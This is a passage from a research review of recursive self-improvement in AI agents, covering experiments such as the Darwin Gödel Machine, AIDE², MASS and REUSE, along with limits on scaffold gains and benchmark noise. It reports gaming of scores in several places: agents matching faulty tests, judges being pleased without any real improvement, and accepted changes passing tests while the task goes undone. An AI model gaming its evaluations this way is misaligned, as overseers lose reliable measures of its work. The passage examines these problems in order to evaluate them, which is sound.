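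The DGM rows show that what its agents had learned did not help them improve a grader. A fixed procedure designed for coding still chose their changes, so even a much better code editor might have received unhelpful instructions. The test therefore shows that DGM's agents gained almost no skill at improving agents that transferred beyond coding, but it does not show whether they became better at improving coding agents.

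#### What the meta agents learned

Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer to general tools that the meta agents wrote for themselves. One tool recorded every generation's score and calculated whether recent generations outscored earlier ones. Another stored conclusions for later generations to read. In a run on paper review, for example, the meta agents noted that generation 55 was the most accurate but rejected too many papers, while generation 64 was better balanced. They recommended combining the two. When a later version accepted 94% of papers, they noted an overcorrection, and the next version set stricter rules.

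The explanation is plausible because tools like these could help on almost any task, but it is based on reading the agents' code. Removing the memory or the score tracker from a transferred meta agent and repeating the test would show how much each contributed.

#### Did the gains continue?

In a longer test, Zhang and colleagues let the meta agents keep editing themselves for 200 iterations on the grading task:

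| Starting hyperagent | Meta agent | Iterations | Best test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred | Fixed | 50 | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |
| Transferred | Free to change | 200 | 0.640 (0.550–0.720) |
| Initial | Free to change | 200 | 0.610 (0.510–0.680) |

The transferred hyperagents improved faster, but the initial ones almost caught up, and the final difference is not statistically significant. Four times as many iterations and the freedom to change the meta agent added only 0.01 to what the transferred hyperagents had reached in 50 iterations. Earlier self-improvement gave the system a head start, but the gains showed no sign of growing.

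Zhang and colleagues note that improvements get harder to find as scores rise, and 0.64 is already close to ProofAutoGrader's 0.67. If scores on this task cannot go much higher, an agent that is better at improving agents could show little gain. Zhang and colleagues say the result supports the possibility that improvements compound, but that their experiments do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

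A hyperagent could decide how to look for improvements, but people still chose the tasks, the models and the method of evaluation, and the models' weights stayed fixed. In the main experiments, people also set the rule for choosing parents, although Zhang and colleagues report preliminary attempts to let the system change it.

### AIDE² improves a research agent

In September 2026, Weco AI described AIDE², a system for improving AI research agents. These agents receive a program and a measurable goal, then edit the program repeatedly to raise its score. An agent is also a program, so the same procedure can improve it. Improving an agent is so similar to the agents' usual task that if skill at a task ever makes an agent better at improving agents, it should do so here.

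Srikanth and colleagues all work for Weco AI. The company runs an agent of this kind in production, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the method works. Their system has an inner loop, in which a research agent works on tasks, and an outer loop, in which another agent rewrites the research agent:

1. The research agent gets a task and a fixed budget in dollars. It can see a public score while it works, and it chooses one solution to submit.
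2. The system scores that solution on private data that the research agent never sees. The average private score over all tasks is the agent's grade.
3. The outer-loop agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, and rewrites the best version so far.
4. The rewrite replaces the best version only if it earns a higher grade.

The tasks covered machine-learning engineering, algorithms for combinatorial problems, and scaffolds for other agents. During the search, every research agent used Gemini 3 Flash, which did at least as well on these tasks as the more expensive models tested on the same budgets. The outer-loop agent used the more capable Claude Opus 4.7, because proposing a rewrite cost much less than testing it.

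#### Seven accepted rewrites

The main run tried 99 rewrites over 8 days and accepted seven, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The company's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, had a grade of 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence that the agent improved. Chen and colleagues calculate that independent noise alone would lead a loop to accept about four of 99 useless changes, and the three AIDE² runs accepted an average of 4.3. Private scoring stops an agent from optimizing directly for its grade, but the outer loop still picks the highest of many noisy grades, so the rise to 0.778 is probably somewhat inflated.

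Four benchmarks that played no part in the selection give much better evidence. ALE-Bench uses difficult optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench uses machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench uses research codebases. In the WeatherBench 2 task, agents improve the core of a physics-based weather model, which is unlike anything in the original tasks. The table shows each score with its standard error:

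| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0% ± 0.9 |
| Agent from step 47 | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7% ± 1.2 |
| Agent from step 85 | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9% ± 1.1 |
| Human-built agent | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |

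The final agent, from step 85, beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks by more than the noise would easily explain. The weather result is less certain than the others because it comes from one task and three runs.

The final agent clearly beat the human-built agent only on ALE-Bench. It probably also did better on the weather task, and the differences on the other two benchmarks are within the noise. The human-built agent did no better on ALE-Bench than the starting agent, a pared-down research agent, so beating it there does not mean that AIDE² overtook two years of useful engineering. Nearly all the progress outside ALE-Bench was made by step 47.

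The changes were sensible. The starting agent always built on its best solution and put its full work history into each prompt. The final agent alternated between five broad strategies, and every five steps it tried a different strategy on its best solution. It also read a short summary instead of the full history, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. Shorter prompts leave more of a fixed dollar budget for further attempts, but that can't explain the whole gain, because the agent also improved on FML-Bench, where the number of steps was limited. In a separate test, the evolved agents also gamed their scores less often.

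#### Who did the improving?

The human-built agent ran the outer loop for the entire main run. Each accepted rewrite became the next agent to improve, but it never did the improving. Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement because each round starts from the last accepted version. It doesn't meet the definition used here, because the improver stayed fixed. The held-out results are good evidence that the agent being rewritten got better, but they don't show that the improver did.

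### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran a separate swap test, called the ignition test. They argue that self-improvement can overcome diminishing returns only if a discovered agent is better at running the outer loop than the agent that discovered it. They compared the step-47 agent with the human-built agent in the outer loop. Each tried to improve the same agent, a copy of the step-47 agent, in three independent runs of 50 steps.

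| Outer-loop agent | Average final grade | Steps to reach about that level |
|---|---|---|
| Step-47 agent | 0.780 | About 20 |
| Human-built agent | 0.782 | About 40 |

The evolved agent may have worked faster, since it approached its final level in about half as many steps. But each side had only three runs, which varied a good deal, so Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They claim only that the evolved agent did not obviously do worse.

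A better improver would also be hard to detect with this test. Both averages ended very close to the 0.778 the main run reached, so the tasks may leave little room for further gains with Gemini 3 Flash. The final grades also come from the same tasks that guided the search. Srikanth and colleagues agree that a firm conclusion would need more runs and a test of every final agent on outside benchmarks, but they consider that too expensive.

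The ignition test also doesn't show whether 47 steps of evolution made the research agent a better improver, because it compares the step-47 agent with a strong human-built agent. Answering that question would require comparing the step-47 agent in the outer loop with the pared-down starting agent it descends from. If the step-47 agent did clearly better, that would be evidence of improver gain, even if both were still worse than the human-built agent.

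### How often do researchers test the improver?

Chen and colleagues counted how many studies provide this kind of evidence. They searched for preprints that used the phrase "recursive self-improvement", or something close to it, in the title or abstract up to 17 October 2026. Of the 114 studies with a working loop and an experiment, 90 described their own system as recursive self-improvement. Among those 90:

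- 60% tested the final system on tasks that had played no part in selection.
- 37% compared it with an alternative that had the same budget.
- 22% repeated the whole loop at least once and audited the results of two or more runs.

These figures may be too generous. An AI assistant did most of the first reading, and it made many more errors than the human reader who checked a random sample. In that sample, only 45% of the studies describing recursive self-improvement used fully separate test tasks, and 14% audited repeated runs. The search also missed similar work that doesn't use the term "recursive self-improvement".

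Twenty-six of the 90 studies claimed to have produced a better improver. An independent reader classified the evidence for each claim:

| Comparison | Studies |
|---|---|
| Earlier and later improvers, identical starts, matched budgets | 4 |
| Earlier and later improvers, identical starts, budgets not clearly matched | 3 |
| Whole run with a changing improver and one with a fixed improver | 7 |
| Another comparison, such as a different method | 9 |
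| None | 3 |

Most of these researchers ran some relevant experiment, and 22 of the 23 comparisons favoured the new system. The usual problem is that the experiment tested something else, so repeating it wouldn't supply the missing evidence. The count also includes only the tests researchers reported, and a study without a swap test may still have produced a better improver.

#### The four matched swap tests

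Chen and colleagues summarise the four studies that compared improvers from identical starts with matched budgets:

| System | Improvers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The original code improver and versions that had improved themselves | Better with GPT-4, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral |
| MetaRSI | The original improver and an updated one | Gains of 4.9 and 7.2 points |
| Sivia | The initial procedure for updating a skill and a learned one | The learned one did better |
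| MASS | Two generations of a model, each designing workflows for agents | The later generation did better |

MetaRSI gives the clearest measure of how much an improver got better. It gave the original and updated improvers identical copies of a system, then tested the results on data kept separate from the search. The updated improver added 2.3 points more than the original, a gain nearly 50% larger.

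STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, shows how much the result can depend on the model. Its improver is code that calls a language model to improve other code, and eventually itself. The self-improved versions helped with GPT-4 but not with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, so the model apparently has to be good enough to recognise and write a useful change to the improver.

The evidence from MASS is weaker because it relies partly on AI judges. One model was the agent, evaluator and optimiser, and another generated the tasks and was one of the two outside judges. The judges' scores rose, but scores stayed flat on two benchmarks that check answers by running code. A later generation may have become better at producing work that these judges score highly without becoming better at the tasks.

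Together, these tests and the November result from Hyperagents support a limited claim of improver gain. In their survey, Wu and colleagues similarly conclude that systems can sometimes improve how they produce later updates, but that existing studies do not establish that improvement reliably accelerates.

#### Successive improvers

Two of the three studies without clearly matched budgets come close to the repeated swap tests needed to support a claim of compounding. In RSIFlow, Huan Zhang and colleagues gave each meta-agent from rounds 0 to 4 the same initial task agent. Ishibashi and colleagues had a model learn to generate procedures over three iterations, then applied each procedure to the same original model.

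Chen and colleagues report a favourable result in both cases. If each study also gave the improvers equal budgets and repeated the series, the differences between successive generations would show whether the gains were growing or shrinking. With unequal budgets, a later improver might do better only because it made more attempts or used more computation on each one.

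## How far can scaffold changes go while the model stays fixed?

Most of the agents described so far kept the same foundation model while their scaffolds changed. Many researchers expect the gains from changing scaffolds to level off, because a scaffold can only draw out ability that the frozen model already has. A better editing tool helps a model make changes it can already work out, but it can't supply an idea the model would never produce. *HarnessX* (2026) introduces the term "scaffolding ceiling" for the point at which an agent has the right tools and information but its model can't use them.

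*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) seems to show a limit to how far scaffold changes can go with a fixed model. A frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, played text-based games and rewrote both its own scaffold and the procedure it used for rewriting. Its progress rose by 15 to 39 percentage points on four moderately difficult sets of games, but not at all on NetHack, a very hard dungeon game. The model may have been too weak for NetHack, or the search may have had too little feedback, because an agent that makes almost no progress scores nearly the same after a good change as after a bad one.

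### How a scaffold adds to what one call can do

A frozen model limits what can happen in a single call, but a scaffold can make many calls, save the answers and run code. A model that makes mistakes when it multiplies two 50-digit numbers can write a short program to multiply them correctly. If the agent keeps the program, every later version of the agent can use it. On this view, the system can keep gaining abilities through code, tools and stored knowledge, even though the model never changes.

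*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) gives a mathematical example. Suppose a model can only tell from a map whether a road leads directly from one town to another. A scaffold can use those answers to work out whether any route leads from A to B. It lists the towns that A leads to directly, then the towns those lead to, and so on until it reaches B or finds no new towns. If a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity is true, no transformer (the standard design for language models) with a fixed number of layers and only a short chain of reasoning can do this alone for every map, however well it is trained.

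Gai and colleagues also tested a scaffold on competition mathematics. The small model Qwen3-1.7B solved 43.6% of the problems when the scaffold called it 85 times per problem and combined its attempts. They then trained a copy of the model on records of those calls to do the same work in one pass. The copy levelled off at about 36%, but a model with 4 billion parameters, trained the same way, matched the scaffold's score. In a separate arithmetic experiment, a longer chain of reasoning also matched the scaffold. A scaffold can therefore take a model beyond what it can do in one pass, but a larger model, or one that reasons for longer, may do as well without one.

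The scaffold still depends on each call being good enough. If the model often misreads the map, the search will miss roads or invent them. If a problem needs an insight that the model has no chance of producing, more calls won't help.

### When the gains have to shrink

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, turn this disagreement into what they call a stationarity dichotomy. Suppose an agent revises its work in rounds, and its quality V always lies between 0 and 1. If round t adds a gain η(t), the gains can't add up to more than the room left at the start:

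η(1) + η(2) + η(3) + … ≤ 1 − V(0)

An agent that starts at 0.2 can gain at most 0.8. If it gained at least 0.01 in every round, it would reach the maximum score of 1 within 80 rounds, so its gains must eventually shrink towards zero. If the agent can choose only from a fixed set of changes, and the best quality they allow is B, its total gain is at most B − V(0). New tools may raise B by making more changes possible. For example, an agent might write a script that runs each test in isolation, then use it in later rounds to check fixes it couldn't check before.

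In the other half of the dichotomy, the set of reachable changes keeps growing fast enough for every round to improve quality by at least some fixed amount, so quality grows without limit. This could happen only on a measure with no maximum, which excludes pass rates because they can't exceed 100%. A growing set of changes isn't enough by itself, because each addition may help less than the one before.

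Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues apply this to a frozen model with two assumptions:

- Rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of reachable changes without altering the model.
- Every model has some maximum quality that no scaffold it can build will exceed.

It follows that the system must eventually level off and that only a change to the model can raise its final ceiling. But the second assumption is the ceiling argument itself, so the result doesn't show that the argument is correct. It also doesn't show how high the ceiling is or rule out acceleration on the way there. For example, an agent that starts at 0.2 could gain 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32 in successive rounds and reach only 0.83.

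Using more agents doesn't necessarily make better results possible. When several agents attempt the same problem and someone picks the best answer, that answer can't be better than the best any one of them could produce. A majority vote helps only if the agents fail on different problems. In a test with 30 agents built on two Claude models, most of the agents failed on 23 of 55 coding tasks. These results apply to choosing among finished answers, not to agents that combine each other's tools, as in Group-Evolving Agents.

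In the same coding experiment, agents had four rounds to fix each bug. Claude Sonnet's average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029. The average included tasks that agents had already solved and couldn't improve further, so the decline may not mean they were approaching a ceiling. The agents also couldn't rewrite their scaffolds. In 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company, the amount of code changed usually fell from commit to commit, but 9,395 sessions by programmers working before AI tools showed the same pattern.

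Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose a better test, which they haven't run. One frozen model would work with four scaffolds: one with no tools, one that lets it run tests, one that also lets it search the code, and one that also lets it write tools and keep them. If better scaffolds only save time, the model should solve the same tasks with all four, given enough attempts. If they expand what the model can do, it should solve tasks with the later scaffolds that it never solves with the earlier ones.

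### What self-editing cannot compute

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) establishes a different kind of limit, on which problems a self-editing agent can solve at all. Let A be the outside resources that the agent can consult, such as a database. Let C(A) be the set of yes-or-no problems that some program with access to A can answer correctly for every input, given unlimited time and memory. If the agent consults only A, and each version always finishes with an answer, then every version solves only problems in C(A), even if the agent edits its solver, its archive and its improver.

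Anything the final version of a self-editing agent can solve was already solvable by some program with the same resources, because one program could start with the original agent, replay all its edits and then run the final version. For example, no program can determine for every other program whether it will eventually stop. An agent that edits itself a million times is still a program, so it can't do this either.

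This result doesn't limit speed, because C(A) doesn't depend on running time. A program that takes a billion years to answer counts the same as one that takes a second. The result doesn't limit benchmark scores either, because a program containing a table of the 500 correct answers would solve a 500-task benchmark. The benchmark therefore lies within C(A) from the start, even if the first agent can't solve any of its tasks.

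Lu gives an example of how much an agent can learn without leaving C(A). A teacher answers "yes" to a number if the sum of certain digits among its last three binary digits is odd. The agent knows the form of this rule but not which digits count. It asks about 1, 2 and 4, each of which has a single 1 among those three digits. From the answers it learns which digits count, and it can then answer correctly for every number without the teacher. The agent has gained an ability it lacked, although a program that already contained the rule could have given the same answers.

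Training the model doesn't remove this limit, because its new weights are a finite list of numbers that a program could have contained from the start. So we can't use Lu's theorem to predict whether a frozen model will level off sooner than one that keeps learning, and Lu explicitly declines to infer any limit on practical improvement from it.

### What happens when the model gets stronger?

A scaffold evolved for one model can still help a better one. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026), an evolved scaffold raised a weaker Qwen model's success rate from 29.2% to 78.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 84.4% to 93.6%. Gemini gained far fewer percentage points, but it had less room to improve. The scaffold cut Qwen's failures by 69% and Gemini's by 59%. Gemini with the original scaffold still outperformed Qwen with the evolved one.

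The Darwin Gödel Machine's (DGM's) scaffolds transferred less reliably. They tripled one newer model's score on SWE-bench but hardly helped Claude models on Polyglot. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that all sixteen evolved agents it examined had lost the ability to do some tasks while gaining others. In *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), adding to the scaffold around a fixed model reduced its performance on earlier tasks by up to 34.7%. An agent with more tools also has more chances to choose the wrong one, so an added tool doesn't necessarily let it do more.

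Newer models seem to need less elaborate scaffolds for many tasks. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, solved 52.8% of coding tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5, a gain of 24 points without a more complex scaffold. But the scaffold can still matter a great deal. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, in which changing the scaffold moved one model's score by as much as 28 points.

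Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, tested recent models directly. Each model began with a 49-line scaffold that had one tool, a command shell. Over five rounds, it attempted 60 tasks per round and then rewrote the scaffold it was running on. Held-out tasks from the same five benchmarks gave these results:

| Model | Gain over the 49-line scaffold |
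|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 5.3 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 points (average of three runs) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.9 points (could be chance) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Scored lower than before |

For the first three models, the evolved scaffolds performed about as well as Codex and Claude Code, which engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic built. That is an achievement for automatic design, but the engineers' extra work added little on these tasks, since the 49-line scaffold was only about five points behind. On five other benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol's evolved scaffold beat the original by an average of 12.5 points. Nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, so elaborate scaffolds remain valuable for some kinds of work.

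Xu's two weaker models gained less, whereas *HarnessX* reports the largest gains for weaker models. These findings can both be true because weaker models have more problems for a good scaffold to fix, but in Xu's experiment each model also had to write its own scaffold. A stronger model can write the scaffold instead. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) studies transfer from strong models to weak ones. In that paper, GPT-5.4-mini with an automatically built scaffold outperformed the full GPT-5.4 without a scaffold on all four benchmarks. This result doesn't show how far GPT-5.4-mini could have improved itself.

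However, *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) suggests that the model writing the changes often matters little. Seven models each improved the scaffolds of the same agents, and the average gains they produced differed by at most 3.1 points on each benchmark. The final scores depended mainly on the model doing the tasks. If this holds more widely, it would limit recursive self-improvement through scaffolds alone, because even a much better improver would produce only slightly better agents.

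#### Gains that disappear under a fairer comparison

Some scaffolds raise scores only by making the model use more computation. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) therefore compares evolved scaffolds with the original agent given the same extra computation. According to Zhou, the evolved scaffolds sometimes did no better.

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) divides the gains from scaffold changes into those caused by overfitting, extra computation and real improvement. Overfitting explains most of the gain on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, and on LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics test. Extra computation explains most of it on a third benchmark, CREATE. Real improvement is clearest on SWE-bench, which most of the systems in earlier sections used. In four settings, the evolved scaffold did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

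### Training the model on what the scaffold learned

If a frozen model is the limit, one remedy is to train it on work that it did with a good scaffold. Multi-Agent Self-Supervision (MASS), one of the systems in the earlier swap tests, does this. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, ran two cycles with the open model Qwen3.6-27B. Each cycle had four steps:

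1. For each research task, the model writes a workflow that divides the work among copies of itself. The workflow specifies each copy's role, what it should report back and the order in which the copies work.
2. The copies carry out the workflow. The same model compares the result with the best so far and revises the workflow.
3. The model makes 18 attempts at each task with the best workflow and ranks them. Lee and colleagues train it on up to 15 of the best attempts per task, without showing it the workflow.
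4. The trained model takes over all these roles in the next cycle.

The model learned to divide up work without being told to. Before training, it successfully delegated part of the task in 1 of 110 attempts. After one cycle it did so in 48, and after two cycles in 87. Its new habits also helped when it was given a workflow. When both models used the same workflows, outside AI judges preferred the first-cycle model's work to the original model's 71% of the time.

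After two cycles, the model's score per output token had risen to 1.2 to 1.6 times its starting value on four research benchmarks. This ratio can rise because the answers are better or because they are shorter. On DSBench, a set of data-science tasks, the score rose by only 2%, from 0.473 to 0.482, so the model must have used at least 15% fewer tokens to reach even the lowest ratio, 1.2. On MLR-Bench, which covers machine-learning research, the score rose by about half, from 1.58 to 2.40, so most of the improvement there came from better work.

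Lee and colleagues also compared successive models on three tasks kept out of training. The judges preferred the first trained model to the original 54% of the time, and the second to the first 61% of the time. The second improvement was larger, but three tasks are too few to show that gains were growing.

MASS can be reconciled with Gai and colleagues' finding that a copy of the same size couldn't absorb all of a scaffold's benefit. Their copy had to do everything in one pass, while the MASS model could still call other copies of itself. The MASS model had to learn when to delegate and what to ask for, which is much easier than doing all the work in one pass.

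### Agents that improve the training process

An agent with a frozen model can also help train the next model. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind reported in 2025. It uses Gemini models to write and revise programs, tests them automatically, and keeps an archive of good ones. AlphaEvolve found a way to run a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini 23% faster, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

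AlphaEvolve had therefore improved the process that produces its own underlying models. But a 1% saving allows only about 1% more training on the same budget, and it would take roughly 70 such savings to double the amount of training. Faster multiplication also doesn't change what the model learns from each example. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI4AI-Bench* that this kind of improvement ends when the software runs as fast as the hardware allows. They expect most compounding to come from better learning algorithms, because every later training run can benefit from them.

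Their benchmark tests whether agents can find such algorithms. An agent gets an existing research project, one GPU and four hours to improve how the project trains a model. The new code then runs from the beginning for up to 12 hours, and a hidden evaluation scores the resulting model. The ten projects include training a small model to write code, teaching an agent to solve puzzles, and removing unneeded weights from a network. A score of 0.1 means the agent matched the project's original algorithm, and 1.0 means a perfect result.

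The average score over 290 attempts was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best with 0.250, and 43% of attempts scored below 0.1, usually because they made the algorithm worse. A perfect score is often unrealistic. For example, it could require a very small model to solve every programming problem. But the raw gains were also small on the two tasks closest to training a reasoning model. The best results across all systems and settings raised the coding score from 12.7% to 13.8% and the competition-mathematics score from 43.6% to 44.9%, and with so many attempts, even those gains could be luck.

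The agents succeeded more clearly when they could replace the whole approach. On the puzzle task, some trained the model to copy optimal moves instead of learning by trial and error, which raised the success rate from 17% to 100%. Of the 263 submissions that Chi and colleagues could classify, 141 only adjusted settings such as the length of training or the learning rate. These averaged 0.126, compared with 0.226 for submissions that changed how the model learned. Stronger systems changed the learning method more often, so the difference may partly reflect the strength of the agents.

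AI4AI-Bench also doesn't complete the loop. The agents trained small models separate from themselves, so a better training algorithm never produced a better agent for the next round.

### How long does each cycle take?

DGM took roughly four hours and $275 to make and test each agent. AIDE² took about two hours per rewrite. An attempt on AI4AI-Bench can take 16 hours, including the training run. The agents' model calls cost about $18 per attempt on average, excluding the GPU. MASS searched for workflows and generated its training examples before running 1,624 training steps in its first cycle.

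These experiments are small, and a new generation of frontier model takes far longer and involves much more than one training run. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the two models in the mini-SWE-agent comparison, nine months apart. At DGM's pace, a scaffold search could have completed more than 1,500 cycles in that time. The scaffold search can try far more ideas, but each new model may make some of the search's discoveries unnecessary.

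## Can the loop outgrow the tests that steer it?

A scaffold search that runs for 1,500 cycles has to evaluate 1,500 new agents. Most changes don't help, so the search needs a score to choose parents and the final agent.

The agents can therefore improve only as far as the score reflects what people want from them, and the longer a search runs, the less certain it is that the score does. Good agents may reach the top score, after which the test can't measure further improvement. There are also more chances to mistake a lucky result for progress, and agents may learn to score well without doing the job.

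### When agents catch up with the test

A pass-or-fail test can distinguish two agents only on tasks where one succeeds and the other fails. Suppose the current agent solves 48 of 50 tasks and a new one solves all 50. If the two were equally good, the new agent would win both of the tasks on which they differ one time in four, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it is better. Suppose instead that the current agent solves 25 tasks and the new one solves 35, including 12 that the current agent failed, but fails 2 that the current agent solved. Equally good agents would produce a result that lopsided less than 1% of the time. Once an agent solves all 50 tasks, the test can't measure any further improvement.

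One remedy is to make the tasks harder as the agents improve. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, tried this with agents that write reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. Five searches scored the robot on ordinary walking throughout, while another five put an obstacle in its path and gradually made it larger. In a final test on jumping, the searches with obstacles averaged 0.365 and the others 0.306. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that could jump, as did three of the others. The sample is small, and people still had to design the harder tasks.

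Researchers found flaws in SWE-bench Verified before agents reached 100% on it. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, and Zhang and colleagues chose it for the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) because people had filtered its tasks, supposedly leaving only solvable ones. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those tasks had tests that reject correct solutions, according to the page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September 2026.

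The audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 tasks have faulty tests. An agent that fixed every bug properly might fail all of these and score 84%. To score higher, it would have to match the quirks of the tests or remember the expected fix, and a search steered by the score would favour changes that help agents do either. The faulty tests matter little for DGM's best agent, which solved 50% of its tasks, but more for recent searches that have approached 80%.

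### When luck looks like progress

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving any task. On a test of 50 tasks, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.071

or about 7 percentage points. A single agent will usually score between 43% and 57%, but a search reports the best of many. If all the agents are equally good and their errors are independent and roughly normal, the best score will on average be:

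| Equally good agents tested | Best score on 50 tasks | Best score on 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 61% | 53% |
| 100 | 68% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 57% |

A larger test reduces the problem, but at DGM's prices, testing one agent on 500 tasks would cost about $2,900. On a fixed budget, testing each agent more thoroughly means testing fewer of them.

The table probably exaggerates the problem for real searches, which usually give every agent the same tasks. If every agent solved the same 25 tasks, they would all score 50% and none would look better than the others. Chen and colleagues also cite studies of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, and Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Those studies found less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts, even though researchers had reused the tests for years.

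### Holding some tasks back

The usual precaution is to judge changes on tasks that the agent hasn't learned from. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) describes an agent that runs on a frozen model and keeps written notes on strategy, reusable skills and step-by-step procedures. In each generation, the agent attempts one set of tasks and rewrites its notes based on the results. The new notes replace the best ones so far only if they score strictly higher on a second set. The final test uses a third set. If no rewrite helps, the agent finishes as it started, without notes.

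Nguyen and colleagues also ran a version that chose its notes using the same tasks it learned from. This agent solved 100% of the ALFWorld household tasks it had learned from but only 66.7% of those in the final test. The agent that chose its notes using held-out tasks solved 67.3% of the final test, and the one without notes solved 63.6%. The perfect score greatly overstated how well the agent would do on new tasks, but holding tasks back barely improved its performance on them.

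The held-out check seemed more important on WebShop, a simulated online shop. There, an agent with no notes scored 0.429, while Dynamic Cheatsheet, an existing method that rewrites its notes without such a check, scored 0.136. Nguyen and colleagues, whose system avoided this loss by rejecting every rewrite, conclude that the check matters more than the notes. But Agent Workflow Memory, which also has no held-out check, got the best WebShop score, 0.460, so Dynamic Cheatsheet may have failed for other reasons.

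Agents can't learn from the tasks that researchers hold out for selection. The protection these tasks provide also weakens if they are reused in every generation, because the search will eventually favour agents that happen to do well on them.

### Statistical guarantees and their price

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule called REUSE that lets a search use the same held-out tasks repeatedly. Ordinary statistical corrections account for the number of candidates but assume that no candidate was designed using the test results. A self-improvement loop breaks this assumption after one round, because each result influences the next proposal.

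REUSE limits what the search can learn from the held-out tasks. After each round, it reveals only which candidate it accepted, if any, and gives no scores or logs. To be accepted, a candidate must win so many of the disputed tasks that luck is a very unlikely explanation.

The rule also gets stricter as the search goes on, because even yes-or-no decisions reveal something about the tests. REUSE accounts for every series of decisions the search could have received. With one candidate per round and five changes accepted so far, there are about 22.5 million possible series by round 80. This strictness lets users limit the chance of accepting even one useless change in the whole run to, say, 5%.

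Sun and colleagues tested the rule on a small language model that repeatedly edited a program for predicting forest cover. Each search lasted 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round. The competing rules used 2,000 held-out examples to decide which changes to keep, and the researchers checked every accepted change on 50,000 others. The averages over 30 searches include imitations of DGM and of the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA):

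| Rule | Changes accepted per search | Share that didn't help | Final gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best candidate if it beats the current program | 13.0 | 19% | 7.04 points |
| SICA-style | 12.3 | 20% | 6.36 points |
| DGM-style | 6.4 | 18% | 3.89 points |
| Keep a small population of top scorers | 14.3 | 21% | 6.72 points |
| Ordinary correction for many tests | 1.3 | 0% | 2.35 points |
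| REUSE | 3.2 | 0% | 7.02 points |

REUSE accepted no useless changes, but its final program was no better than the simplest rule's, so the useless changes that the simplest rule accepted evidently did little lasting harm. The model that proposed the changes stayed the same throughout this experiment. Useless changes might do more harm in an agent that edits itself, because a bad change can also damage the agent's ability to make the next change.

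The main price of REUSE is that it misses small improvements. The smallest gain it can reliably detect is roughly

√(2 × d × L / n)

where n is the number of held-out tasks, d is the share of tasks on which the two agents differ, and L grows as the rule gets stricter. Suppose there are 500 tasks, the agents differ on 30% of them, and the search tests one candidate per round with an overall error limit of 5%. In the first round, a candidate must be about 8 points better than the current agent. By round 80, after five accepted changes, it must be about 20 points better. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's (HGM's) entire gain on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified was about 8 points, so REUSE would probably have rejected most of its individual steps. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of rules, some such rise in the threshold is unavoidable.

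A looser guarantee would let more improvements through. The method in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) limits the expected share of bad updates among those accepted. With a limit of 10%, a user would expect no more than about one in ten accepted updates to be bad.

Strict acceptance rules also conflict with open-ended search. They would have discarded the two weaker ancestors of DGM's best SWE-bench agent. A search could avoid this by keeping weaker agents in the archive and applying the strict rule only when choosing the final agent.

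### When agents game the score

Even a precise score can measure the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues cite a robotics study in which the accepted changes to a robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the target task. More tests of the same kind would not have revealed the problem, because the skills already passed such tests.

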